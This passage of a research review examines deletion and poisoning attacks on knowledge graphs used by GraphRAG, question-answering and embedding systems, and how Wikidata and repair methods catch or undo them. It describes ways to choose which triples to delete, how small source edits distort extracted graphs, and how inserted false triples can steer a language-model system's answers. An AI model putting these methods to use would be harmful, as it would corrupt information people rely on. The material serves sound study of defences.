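Tang and colleagues tested deletion alone in one configuration, which combined HotpotQA, the passage-search model BGE, and the language model LLaMA3-8B. They report answer F1 and retrieval F1, which compares the sentences the system retrieved with those labeled in the benchmark as supporting the answer.

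| Condition | Answer F1 | Retrieval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.558 | 0.383 |
| Random deletion | 0.553 | 0.384 |
| Bridge deletion | 0.528 | 0.370 |

Bridge deletion lowered answer F1 by three points, compared with half a point for random deletion. With 7,405 questions, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The three-point loss is small, but it is close to the whole benefit Zhu and colleagues found from following the graph outward. This comparison is rough, because the version Tang and colleagues ran scored about 11 points lower than the original when both used the same search and language models.

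Deleting bridge triples, which connect documents, did more damage than deleting the same number of triples at random, but the effect levelled off as the share of deleted triples grew. Tang and colleagues note that bridge triples make up only a small fraction of each evidence graph, so an attacker who deletes more triples soon has to delete ones that don't connect documents.

Other experiments suggest that random deletion does so little because many extracted triples are clutter. When Zhu and colleagues randomly deleted 5% and then 10% of their whole graph, answer F1 fell from 0.663 to 0.662 and 0.654, respectively. In *MemGraphRAG*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed 40% of the triples, choosing the rarest kinds, and accuracy rose slightly, from 64.85% to 65.28%. In *Less is More* (2025), merging duplicate entities made extracted graphs much smaller and improved the answers.

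Random deletion does matter when it is heavy and the system relies on the graph alone. In *A2RAG*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted 40% of the nodes, along with their triples, but left the documents unchanged. They measured how much of the necessary evidence appeared in the top five results for 200 HotpotQA questions. This share fell from 67.5% to 44.5% for LightRAG, which they used as a graph-only system. Ordinary text search, which doesn't use the graph, stayed at about 58%, so it outperformed LightRAG once the graph was damaged. A system designed to go back from the graph to the source text fell from 73.6% to 59.7%.

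A system that cites its sources may show an attacker what to delete. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026), a language model explored a graph built from documents and cited the entities that supported its answer, usually about two. When the researchers removed those entities and asked again, accuracy fell from 76% to 36%. It was 84% when they removed the same number of other entities at random. A simpler GraphRAG system's accuracy fell from 60% to 28%, compared with 58.7% after random removal.

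These percentages come from only 25 questions, so the apparent gain from random removal is just two questions. Removing an entity also removes every triple attached to it, which makes it a stronger attack than deleting a single triple. But Terrenzi and colleagues had excluded the questions that the language model could answer without any documents, so memory is unlikely to explain the answers that survived.

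### Deletion combined with a reworded question

Tang and colleagues designed bridge deletion mainly as an addition to another attack. In that attack, the attacker changes a few words of the question, keeping its meaning close to the original, so that relevant passages rank lower in the search. One version uses only the search rankings, and a stronger one uses the internals of the search model. The table shows retrieval F1 in the same configuration as before:

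| Question | Graph intact | After bridge deletion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.383 | 0.370 | 0.013 |
| Reworded using the rankings | 0.379 | 0.313 | 0.066 |
| Reworded using the model's internals | 0.335 | 0.318 | 0.017 |

Rewording the question with the rankings barely changed retrieval while the graph was intact, but deletion then did five times as much harm as with the original question. Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph was making up for poor retrieval. In the film example, rewording the question might push Temple's biography out of the ten most similar passages, and the cast triple would bring it back. Deleting that triple would do little harm if the search had already found the biography, but a lot if the graph was the only way to reach it.

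The last row is compatible with this explanation. If stronger rewording makes the search start from the wrong passages altogether, following their triples won't lead back to the evidence, so deleting triples does less additional harm.

However, the explanation relies on a result that looks unusual. Tang and colleagues tried the same kind of rewording in 18 combinations of question set, search model and language model. In 17 of them, rewording lowered retrieval F1 by 2.6 to 4.9 points with the graph intact, so the graph did not fully make up for the poorer search. The combination in the table is the exception, with a loss of about half a point. If rewording had lowered F1 by a typical amount there, deletion would have accounted for a further loss of roughly two to four points instead of 6.6. Comparing the passages before and after the system follows the graph would test the explanation more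 directly.

Adding deletion to the stronger rewording lowered retrieval F1 in all 18 combinations, by just under two points on average. It had less effect on the answers. With LLaMA3-8B, rewording lowered average answer F1 from 30.8% to 14.7%, and adding deletion lowered it to 13.9%. In one combination, answer F1 rose slightly after the deletion.

Missing evidence may not explain all of the damage from rewording. In the configuration shown in the table, the stronger version cut answer F1 from 0.558 to 0.286, although retrieval F1 fell by only 0.048. If the language model also received the reworded question, it may sometimes have answered a different question correctly. The measured effect of deletion doesn't have this problem because the question stays the same.

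Tang and colleagues also tried two other ways of using the same graph to select passages. One spreads relevance outward from the entities the search finds, and the other groups related entities into communities. Adding deletion to the stronger rewording lowered retrieval F1 by about one point for each method, and answer F1 by a similar amount. Random deletion alone again had almost no effect.

### When the answer is present but out of reach

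Checking whether the retrieved evidence still contains the answer can miss this kind of damage. The clearest example is the test in which Kumar and Mishra reworded questions but deleted no triples. Their 3,531 multi-hop questions divide as follows:

- The system answered 24 (0.68%) correctly.
- 2,588 had the answer in the subgraph, but the system didn't give it.
- 919 had no correct answer in the subgraph.

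Kumar and Mishra conclude that the subgraph often contained the answer but lacked the path that the graph neural network needed to reach it. When they used a retrieval method that took the new wording into account, the subgraph contained the answer in 63.3% of cases instead of 74%, but accuracy rose to 29.8%. That method started from the correct entities, which the benchmark supplied. When the software had to identify the entities itself, a similar method reached 15.0%.

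The subgraphs for the original and reworded questions overlapped by about 88%, yet the network did well with the original subgraph and failed with the other, which is hard to reconcile with their account. A few crucial triples may have made the difference, or the comparison may have changed something besides the wording. In a related test with synonyms, Kumar and Mishra attribute a loss of accuracy to a change in how the system chose its starting entities. The two methods produced subgraphs that overlapped by only 4%. The same change could have contributed to the failure here.

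Deleting a triple can leave an entity in the subgraph but make it unreachable. If an attacker removes the triple linking Ana's employer to Lyon, France may stay in the subgraph because of other triples, but the network can no longer follow the path from Ana to France. An operator who checks only whether France is present would miss the deletion.

A language model that reads passages depends less on an unbroken path of triples. If it receives both the film article and Temple's biography, it can connect them even if the cast triple is missing from the graph. It has difficulty when it receives only the biography, which includes the words "Chief of Protocol" but not the fact that Temple starred in the film.

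The near-total collapse also depended on the retrieval method. A system that matches patterns of triples in one pass still answered 59.2% of the reworded questions correctly. On a set of film questions, where the retrieval step collects the neighbourhood of the starting entity, the same kind of rewording lowered the original system's score by only 6.9 points.

### Losing triples when the source text changes

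An attacker may be able to remove triples by editing the documents from which a graph is built. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) made small edits to source documents, without access to the graph, and then let GraphRAG systems build their graphs from the altered text.

They changed 60 of the 134,072 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 of the 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, less than 0.05% of each. The edits made the software treat several mentions of one entity as separate entities, so the graph no longer connected facts that should have shared a node.

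| System | Text | Connections before and after | Original nodes kept | Original connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG | War article | 379, 390 | 56% | 28% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | *The Little Prince* | 119, 121 | 58% | 35% |
| LightRAG | War article | 388, 378 | 43% | 14% |
| LightRAG | *The Little Prince* | 175, 167 | 39% | 23% |

New connections replaced most of the original ones, so the graphs stayed about the same size. An operator who monitored only the number of triples would see little change. Because the altered graph contains facts that the original didn't, this isn't pure deletion, and the guarantee that a monotone query can only lose answers doesn't apply.

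Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% for Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% for LightRAG. Wen and colleagues wrote only 20 to 30 questions for each document, so a 45-point drop is about 9 to 14 questions.

Some of the changes in the graphs may not come from the edits, because a language model can extract different triples from the same text on different runs. Wen and colleagues don't compare the altered graphs with ones rebuilt from unaltered text. But rebuilding alone is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy. When they replaced words with synonyms instead and rebuilt the graphs, accuracy fell only to 85% on both systems.

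Edits to the documents can affect any question that uses the graph, unlike the deletions Tang and colleagues tested. The edits take effect only when the operator builds or updates the graph, but rebuilding it won't undo the damage until someone corrects the text.

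## Attacks that delete facts before a model is trained on the graph

Deletions aimed at a knowledge graph embedding have no effect until the operator retrains the model. Edits to source documents also take effect only after a delay.

### How a model predicts a missing triple

TransE, one of the simplest embedding models, treats a relation as a movement from one point to another. It scores a triple as

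*f*(*s*, *r*, *o*) = −‖*s* + *r* − *o*‖

where *s*, *r* and *o* are the vectors for the subject, relation and object, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose France is at (1, 2) and the relation "capital" is (3, −1). Adding them gives (4, 1). If Paris is at (4, 1.1) and Lyon is at (2, 5), Paris scores −0.1 and Lyon about −4.5, so the model predicts Paris. Training adjusts the vectors until triples in the graph score higher than false ones, which the software makes by swapping in other subjects or objects.

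Once other software has identified the entity and relation in the one-hop question "What is the capital of France?", the model can answer it by completing (France, capital, ?). The model ranks every entity, so it always has a top candidate. A successful deletion therefore produces a wrong answer rather than no answer, unless the operator sets a minimum score.

Researchers test these models on triples kept out of the training data. The attacker deletes evidence from which the model infers the target fact, since the fact itself isn't in the training graph to delete. A SPARQL query for it would return nothing even before the attack. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model and pick about 100 held-out triples that it ranks first. For each target, they delete one training triple that shares an entity with it. They then retrain the model and measure how far the targets have fallen in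 the ranking.

The usual measure is *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. A correct answer in second place counts as 0.5 and one in tenth place as 0.1. *Hits@10* is the share of correct answers that rank in the top ten.

Most of the experiments use two graphs. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English words, and FB15k-237 comes from Freebase. The average entity appears in about four training triples in WN18RR and about 37 in FB15k-237. This difference affects the results more than the choice of attack does.

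### Choosing which triple to delete

The most reliable method is to delete each candidate in turn, retrain the model and measure the change in the target's score. This is far too slow for a large graph, so attackers estimate the effect instead.

#### Estimating the effect on the target's score

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, introduced CRIAGE, an estimate that assumes deleting a triple changes only the vector of the object it shares with the target. On two small graphs, CRIAGE's ranking of candidates had correlations of 0.94 and 0.99 with the true ranking from retraining, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking candidates by the model's own score gave correlations of about zero, so the facts a model scores highest aren't necessarily the ones its predictions depend on.

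In one CRIAGE example, the model predicts that Princess Henriette was a parent of Violante of Bavaria. In the graph, Henriette is married to Ferdinand Maria, and Violante is his child. CRIAGE selects the triple linking Ferdinand Maria to Violante for deletion.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, used a different estimate. Their attack gives each candidate a benefit score, *B*, and deletes the candidates with the highest scores:

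*B* = *f*(*s*, *r*, *o*) − *λf*(*s* + *ε*, *r*, *o*)

- *s* is the vector of the target's subject, which the candidate triple shares.
- *r* and *o* are the vectors of the candidate's relation and object.
- *f* is the model's scoring function.
- *ε* is a small shift in *s*, in the direction that lowers the target's score fastest.
- *λ* is a constant that sets how much the second term counts.

The first term is high if the candidate fits the subject's current position, which suggests that the candidate helped put the subject there. The second is high if the candidate would still fit after the shift, so keeping it helps the attacker. The attack therefore deletes triples that fit the subject's current position well but would fit poorly after the shift.

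Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 randomly chosen targets. On WN18, an earlier version of WN18RR, one deletion per target lowered TransE's Hits@10 from 0.70 to 0.26, while a random deletion resulted in 0.71. On FB15k, an earlier version of FB15k-237, four deletions per target lowered Hits@10 from 0.49 to 0.37, while random deletions resulted in 0.54.

They also tried deleting triples that don't touch the target's entities, which an operator is less likely to check. This attack was much weaker because most of the effect fades before it reaches the target. Five such deletions per target on WN18 lowered TransE's Hits@10 only to 0.68, and 20 per target on FB15k lowered it to 0.44.

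#### Finding influential training examples

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, chose which triples to delete using existing methods for explaining a prediction by finding the training examples behind it. The most elaborate method, *influence functions*, estimates how removing an example would change the trained model. The simplest represents each triple as a vector and picks the neighbouring triple whose vector is closest in direction to the target's. All these methods require access to the trained vectors.

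The simple method worked as well as influence functions on DistMult, a model that multiplies the subject, relation and object vectors position by position and adds up the results. On WN18RR, it lowered MRR from 1 to 0.25, compared with 0.28 for influence functions and 0.87 for deleting a random neighbour. It failed on ConvE, which processes the vectors with a small neural network. The method left MRR at 0.87, while influence functions lowered it to 0.22.

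#### Using logical rules

An attacker can also choose effective deletions without seeing the model. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, spent 100 seconds extracting rules from the training data. Each rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are correct. To attack a target, their software finds the highest-confidence rule that predicts it and deletes a triple the rule relies on.

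For example, one rule, with a confidence of 0.76, predicts that people have the nationality of the country where they were born. It explains the prediction that Miyuki Sawashiro is Japanese using two triples, one for her birth in Tokyo and one for Tokyo's location in Japan. The attack deletes one of the two at random. Choosing the triple takes about a twentieth of a second.

#### Asking a language model

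*LLMAtKGE*, from October 2025, uses a multiple-choice question to have a language model choose which triple to delete. Software first narrows the triples around the target to a short list, and the language model then picks one and explains why.

In one case, the target was (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia). The five candidates included the same link in reverse, (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish). The language model chose only this triple, on the grounds that each direction is evidence for the other. The remaining four linked pyrexia to words such as "pyrectic" and "symptom".

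In its standard form, DistMult always gives the target fact and the reversed triple the same score, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Training on one is therefore equivalent to training on the other, so deleting the reversed triple comes close to deleting the target fact.

The table shows MRR after one deletion per target, as reported for LLMAtKGE. Lower figures mean a stronger attack. ComplEx extends DistMult to distinguish a triple from its reverse.

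| Graph | Model | Random | Influence functions | Rules | LLMAtKGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
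| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

LLMAtKGE did best against three of the four models on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, its advantage over random deletion ranged from 0.01 to 0.12, and other methods often matched or beat it. The language model's reasoning may add little on WN18RR, because in the published case the software had already put the reversed triple at the top of the list.

### How much of the drop comes from the deletion

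The random-deletion figures for FB15k-237 look surprisingly low. Each target initially ranked at or near the top, and removing one random triple from a well-connected graph shouldn't lower MRR by a third. Betz and colleagues found two reasons why it can appear to do so.

The first is a flaw in how earlier experiments measured rank. Many questions have several correct answers, so researchers normally leave the other known answers out of the ranking. Otherwise, a model would be penalized for ranking one correct film above another. After an attack, the procedure used by Bhardwaj and colleagues kept some of these answers in the ranking and counted them as errors. Betz and colleagues applied that procedure to ComplEx on FB15k-237 without deleting anything or retraining the model, and MRR fell from 1 to 0.756. With a real attack it fell to 0.619, so almost two-thirds of the apparent damage came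 from the measurement. The random-deletion results for LLMAtKGE are close to those of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which suggests that the LLMAtKGE results contain the same error.

The second reason is that retraining on the same data produces a slightly different model, because training starts from random numbers. The targets are triples that the first model happened to rank first, and a second model will rank some of them lower.

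Betz and colleagues corrected the measurement, added a comparison in which they retrained the model without deleting anything, and averaged five runs:

| Graph | Model | Retraining only | Random deletion | Best earlier method | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
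| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

On WN18RR, one well-chosen deletion still ruins most predictions. On FB15k-237, it lowers MRR by only four or five points more than retraining does, and random deletion has no clear effect.

Reversed triples explain much of the gap. WN18RR contains many triples along with their reverses, such as (break, related form, breakable) and (breakable, related form, break), and a model that has trained on the reverse of a target easily ranks the target first. Choosing targets that the model ranks first therefore favours those that depend on a single triple. The attack would probably do less damage to a typical WN18RR prediction.

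Targets in FB15k-237 often have several independent kinds of supporting evidence. If an attacker deletes Sawashiro's birthplace, the graph still contains the facts that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, and other rules predict her nationality from those facts. Betz and colleagues found this backup evidence by attacking the same target repeatedly, each time ignoring the triples they had already deleted. An attacker allowed more deletions could remove all of it the same way, but Betz and colleagues didn't measure how many deletions that would take.

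### Making the whole model worse

Some attackers may want to damage a model's overall performance instead of changing one prediction. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) deleted 10% of the training triples, about 27,000 from FB15k-237 and 8,700 from WN18RR. They extracted rules from the graph and deleted the triples that the most reliable rules predict, leaving the model with fewer examples of each pattern.

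On FB15k-237, this lowered TransE's Hits@10 from 48.2% to 44.8%, while random deletion lowered it to 45.4%. The advantage over random deletion was about one point or less for five of the seven models and larger for the other two, which make their predictions from rules. For one of them, RNNLogic, Hits@10 fell from 48.5% to 38.1%, compared with 45.3% after random deletion. On WN18RR, the advantage was about three to four points for the same five models and ten for RNNLogic.

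With a budget this large, random deletion already removes a lot of useful evidence, so choosing triples carefully adds less damage. For single targets on WN18RR, by contrast, selection accounts for nearly all of the damage.

In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can see the scores a model gives to triples. They sorted the training triples into ten groups by score, picked triples from one group, and replaced the subject, relation or object of each with a random alternative. The attack therefore deletes true triples and inserts false ones. They tested eight models on five graphs, with budgets of 2%, 4% and 6%.

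At 6%, the attack lowered MRR on FB15k-237 by 4.9% to 12.4% of its original value, compared with 4.4% to 9.3% for random replacements. On WN18RR, the attack lowered it by 13.0% to 44.5%, and random replacements by 6.9% to 30.9%. The comparison favors the attack because its figures come from whichever of the ten groups did the most damage. Even if the groups were equally important, the worst of ten results would usually be worse than a single random one. For one model on WN18RR, MRR also fell less at 4% than at 2%, which suggests that chance has a sizeable effect.

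The most damaging group to delete depended on the graph. In the three denser graphs, it usually contained triples with middling to high scores, and in the two sparser ones, more often triples with low scores. Memariani and colleagues suggest that low-scoring triples in a sparse graph often involve rare entities, and each triple may provide much of what the model can learn about those entities. In a dense graph, the highest-scoring triples tend to have plenty of other support, so losing one matters less.

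### Adding facts instead of deleting them

Against embedding models, a single deletion usually does more damage than a single insertion. In the corrected tests by Betz and colleagues on WN18RR, one deletion per target lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.24, while one insertion lowered it only to 0.88. The inserted triple competes with the evidence for the target but doesn't remove it. On FB15k-237, neither attack did much, and the MRR was 0.82 after deletion and 0.84 after insertion. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on WN18, even six insertions per target lowered TransE's Hits@10 only to 0.53, while one deletion lowered it to 0.26.

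Adding false triples can do more damage than deleting true ones when the budget is a share of the graph. Zhao and colleagues found that TransE's Hits@10 on FB15k-237 fell to 42.3% when they added false triples equal to 10% of the graph, and to 44.8% when they deleted 10%. On WN18RR, a rule-based model called NCRL scored about 61% before and after the deletions but 43.7% after the insertions, apparently because it learned false rules from them.

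The main advantage of insertion is control over the wrong answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues selected 100 triples from the YAGO3-10 graph that DistMult ranked first by a narrow margin. When they added a triple that raised the runner-up's score, only 50.5% of the correct answers stayed in first place, compared with 58% when the added triple lowered the correct answer's score and 87.6% when it was random. They argue that a false fact's score is easier to change because the graph contains no evidence for that fact. An attacker who only deletes triples can push the correct answer down, but whichever entity was next in the ranking takes its place.

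The difference is clearer in systems that retrieve triples for a language model. ROAR, an attack from 2023, added facts to steer a system towards an answer the attacker had chosen in advance. *RAG Safety* applies the same idea to four newer systems, including RoG and G-Retriever. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct answer. A language model generates wrong answers of the right type, and the attacker matches them to entities already in the graph. A second model generates chains of relations that could connect the question to each wrong answer, and the attacker inserts the triples needed to complete a chain.

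For example, if a system is asked in which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed, adding one triple that links Manchester to England can lead it to answer "United Kingdom". Deleting triples couldn't produce that answer unless the graph already contained a path to it.

The systems retrieved at least one inserted triple for more than 90% of the attacked questions. The attack still failed in some cases because the language model ignored a false triple that conflicted with what it had learned in training. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were also easier to mislead. Deleting a triple can also fail against these systems, because the language model may remember the missing fact from training.

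*RAG Safety* considers only insertion, partly because many graphs require extra permission to edit or delete existing facts. An attacker who could both insert and delete triples could replace the correct triple with a false one, so that the two wouldn't compete.

### What applies to systems that read stored triples

Redundancy matters whether a model infers a fact or a query looks it up, because a fact with only one source of support is fragile. Randomly deleting facts near the target is a weak attack in both cases.

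Which triple to delete depends on whether the system looks facts up or uses an embedding model. If a query reads the stored triple (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), the attacker has to delete that triple, because deleting its reverse changes nothing. An embedding model retrained after the same deletion might still infer the fact from the reverse triple. LoSA deletes triples that contain the answer and use a relation from the query. This rule suits a system that looks facts up, but it would miss the triple giving Sawashiro's birthplace when the question is about her nationality.

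Backup evidence also protects the two kinds of system differently. An embedding model learns patterns such as "people born in Tokyo are usually Japanese" during training and applies them automatically. A SPARQL query uses only the relations written into it. Systems that pass triples to a language model are in between. The language model could infer a person's nationality if it received the birthplace, but the BRINK benchmark showed that these systems often fail to retrieve such evidence. The redundancy that makes FB15k-237 hard to attack through retraining may therefore give much less protection to a KGQA system that reads the same graph directly.

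## Whether deletions in real graphs would be noticed or repaired

Most experiments so far have used private copies of graphs, with nobody monitoring them. On a public graph, other people can see a deletion and reverse it. Even if nobody does, a question-answering system may be able to restore the missing triple or find the answer elsewhere.

### How Wikidata's editors catch bad edits

Almost anyone can remove a statement from Wikidata. Extra permissions are needed mainly to edit protected pages or delete whole items, although *RAG Safety* gives Wikidata as an example of a graph where editing or deleting facts requires them. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 4.8 million edits, in which unregistered editors had made 14% of the removals.

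Wikidata records every edit in the item's history, so other editors can see deletions. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to reverse an edit. Anyone can undo a change or restore an earlier version of the item. About 200 administrators and other trusted users could also "roll back" an item, which reverses all of the latest editor's consecutive changes with one click. Wikidata's rules reserve rollback for vandalism and test edits.

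Researchers use these reversals to estimate how common vandalism is. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) counted 82 million manual edits between October 2012 and June 2016. Editors had rolled back about 198,000 of them, or 0.24%.

That figure leaves out vandalism that nobody caught. In the 2015 study, a reviewer checked 1,000 edits that nobody had reversed and found 11 cases of vandalism. At that rate, editors had missed about 800,000 cases by 2016, four times as many as they had rolled back. Because the estimate rests on only 11 cases, the true number could easily be half or twice that.

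Many of these edits have little to do with triples that answer questions. In the 2015 data, about 57% of vandalism affected names and descriptions, and about 40% affected statements or links to Wikipedia articles.

Trokhymovych and colleagues give separate figures for removals. Their data comes from edits that people made through Wikidata's website between September 2021 and September 2023:

| Type of change | Number in the dataset | Share reverted |
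|---|---|---|
| Adding something | 4.60 million | 11% |
| Changing something | 1.09 million | 29% |
| Removing something | 0.53 million | 35% |

Removals made up about 9% of all changes but about 18% of the reverted ones. The percentages in the table are much higher than on Wikidata as a whole because the researchers included only a sample of the unreverted edits. The removals include names and descriptions as well as statements.

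Editors clearly notice removals, but these figures don't measure what share of harmful removals they catch, because unnoticed harmful removals count as good edits in the dataset.

Trokhymovych and colleagues report that vandalism lasted more than twice as long in non-English text as in English text, but they don't say how long a reversal usually takes.

The delay matters most for systems that read the live graph, which lose the triple almost immediately and get it back soon after someone reverts the edit. A system that loads a weekly copy will miss most short-lived deletions. A deletion that lasts two hours has about a 1 in 84 chance of overlapping with the copy. If the copy is made in that window, the system will lack the triple for a week.

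DBpedia is more like the weekly copy. A triple lost through a Wikipedia edit returns only at the first extraction after someone corrects the article. DBpedia therefore depends on Wikipedia's editors, who have many edits to review, to notice the problem. Heindorf and colleagues cite a manual check of 30,000 Wikipedia edits that found about 7% were vandalism. That figure isn't directly comparable with Wikidata's 0.24%, which counts only the cases that editors rolled back.

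### How well software detects bad edits

Wikidata receives about 10 edits per second, too many for people to check them all. In 2016, Wikimedia developed ORES, a system that gives each edit a risk score so that reviewers can start with the most suspicious. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) describes the classifier behind it and reports that reviewers could skip up to 98% of edits and still see 89% of the vandalism. ORES relies mainly on information about the edit and the editor, plus a few simple checks, such as whether someone changed a date of birth.

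Trokhymovych and colleagues designed a replacement that also uses the content of each change. It compares the item before and after the edit and describes each difference as text, labeled as an addition, a removal or a change. If someone deleted the triple for France's capital, the text would name France, the relation "capital" and Paris, and label the triple as removed. A language model scores each difference. A second model combines the average score with information about the edit and the editor to estimate the chance that someone will revert the edit.

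The new system was tested on three months of edits that hadn't been used for training. Reviewers using it would have to check 29% of all edits to catch 99% of those that people had reverted, compared with 55% using ORES. To catch 90%, they would have to check 9%. The new system also did better than ORES on 755 edits labelled by an experienced editor.

In 2016, people made about 80,000 edits to Wikidata per day. At that rate, catching 99% of the bad ones would still mean checking roughly 20,000 edits daily. If 0.2% of edits are vandalism, these results imply that only about one in 20 edits flagged at the 90% setting would be vandalism.

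Trokhymovych and colleagues don't report accuracy for removals separately, so it isn't clear how often the system would flag a deletion like the ones in this article's examples. A language model may flag the removal of Paris as the capital of France, but for an obscure fact, the text alone may not show whether the editor deleted something true or corrected a mistake. The system was also trained on edits that people had reverted, so it had no examples of harmful deletions that everyone missed.

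Wikimedia's engineers put the new system on a test server in November 2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, a log of the work. When they replaced a fixed list of entity names with the current names from Wikidata, the scores of three of six test edits changed, one of them from 0.05 to 0.44. The system's accuracy in everyday use may therefore differ from the published results.

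In April 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies data to companies, added the risk scores to its Wikidata feeds. A company could use them to keep its old version of an item until someone has checked a high-risk edit. This would protect against harmful deletions that the software flags, but also delay some corrections.

### When a bad edit reached Siri

In October 2017, Apple's voice assistant Siri told users that Bulgaria's national anthem was the pop song "Despacito". The anthem is actually "Mila Rodino", as Segarra noted in *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria* (2017). IBTimes UK's *Siri mistakenly said the national anthem of Bulgaria is 'Despacito'* described the cause as unclear, but Trokhymovych and colleagues attribute the answer to vandalism of Bulgaria's Wikidata entry.

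Deletion alone can't explain why Siri returned a pop song as Bulgaria's national anthem. Removing the real anthem could have left Siri without an answer, but for Siri to return the song, someone must have added it or replaced the real anthem with it.

In another case of replacement, vandals swapped the picture in Donald Trump's Wikipedia article for an obscene image, and Siri showed it in answers about him, according to iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*. A Wikipedia administrator told iMore that three accounts kept adding the image for about two hours while other editors removed it. Siri switched between the two pictures during that time, so it was picking up both the vandalism and the corrections quickly.

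Neither case shows that deletions are harmless or rare. The "Despacito" error made the news because it was funny and obviously wrong. If Siri had said it didn't know Bulgaria's anthem, users would probably have blamed Siri, and nobody would have looked for a missing triple.

Pokharel and colleagues say that coordinated misinformation campaigns have targeted Wikidata, but they cite a list of political editing incidents on Wikipedia. That list is weak evidence for attacks on Wikidata and contains little information about deletions.

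### Private graphs

A company's private graph has no crowd of volunteers checking it, and its likelier attackers are insiders or people who have broken into the triple store. The store may not keep a history, and if it doesn't, a deleted triple is lost unless the operator has a log or a backup.

A missing triple can also look like an ordinary mistake. *RAG Safety* notes that automatically built private graphs contain errors from extracting facts and matching names to entities. An operator who finds a triple missing may assume the software never extracted it.

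The operator of a private graph can limit who can delete triples, require approval for large changes and keep a protected copy. If only a few people or programs normally change the graph, an unexpected deletion should also stand out more than among Wikidata's constant edits. None of the studies discussed here tested how quickly a company would notice such a deletion.

### Restoring deleted triples from text

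If nobody notices a deletion, a system may be able to recover the fact from another source. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (June 2026) tested this with TGComplete, which searches Wikipedia articles for missing triples.

The researchers used the deletion procedure from Generate-on-Graph (GoG) at rates of 20% and 40%, with 300 questions for each rate from both CWQ and WebQSP. TGComplete follows the graph until it needs a triple that it can't find, such as (France, capital, ?). It then takes these steps:

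1. It retrieves five passages about France and its capital from a collection of 6,040 Wikipedia articles. If the collection doesn't cover the subject, it searches Wikipedia directly.
2. A language model picks a possible answer from the passages.
3. The system rejects the answer if it conflicts with a triple already in the graph.
4. Otherwise, it calculates a score and accepts the triple if the score is at least 0.5.
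5. If it rejects the triple, it searches again up to twice, then leaves the gap unfilled.

The score is

*S* = 0.35*m* + 0.65*e*

where *m* rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles that mention both entities close together. The value of *e* depends on whether the language model thinks the passages support the triple. It is 1 for yes, 0.6 for uncertain and 0 for no.

The researchers compared TGComplete with GoG, which accepts whatever triple its language model suggests. These are the results with 40% of the relevant triples deleted:

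| Questions | System | Triples added | Added triples that match a deleted one | Deleted triples recovered | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | GoG | 507 | 2.6% | 8.8% | 39.3% |
| CWQ | TGComplete | 158 | 15.2% | 6.5% | 38.3% |
| WebQSP | GoG | 370 | 13.5% | 5.9% | 64.0% |
| WebQSP | TGComplete | 257 | 21.4% | 4.7% | 68.3% |

TGComplete's additions were more often right, but at best about one in five matched a deleted triple. The others weren't necessarily false, because an added triple could be true without having been deleted. Still, TGComplete recovered less than 7% of the missing triples, far too few to repair the graph.

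Neither system had a clear lead in answering questions. The differences between them were small enough to be chance.

#### Why a correct triple may have no source

TGComplete also rejected many correct triples. On CWQ, 24% of the triples it turned down were correct, and on WebQSP, 50% were.

The main reason is that Wikipedia often doesn't state the fact in a form the system can confirm. The researchers took the correct triples that either system had proposed and searched all 6,040 articles for supporting text. They found none for 76% to 96% of the triples, depending on the system and the question set.

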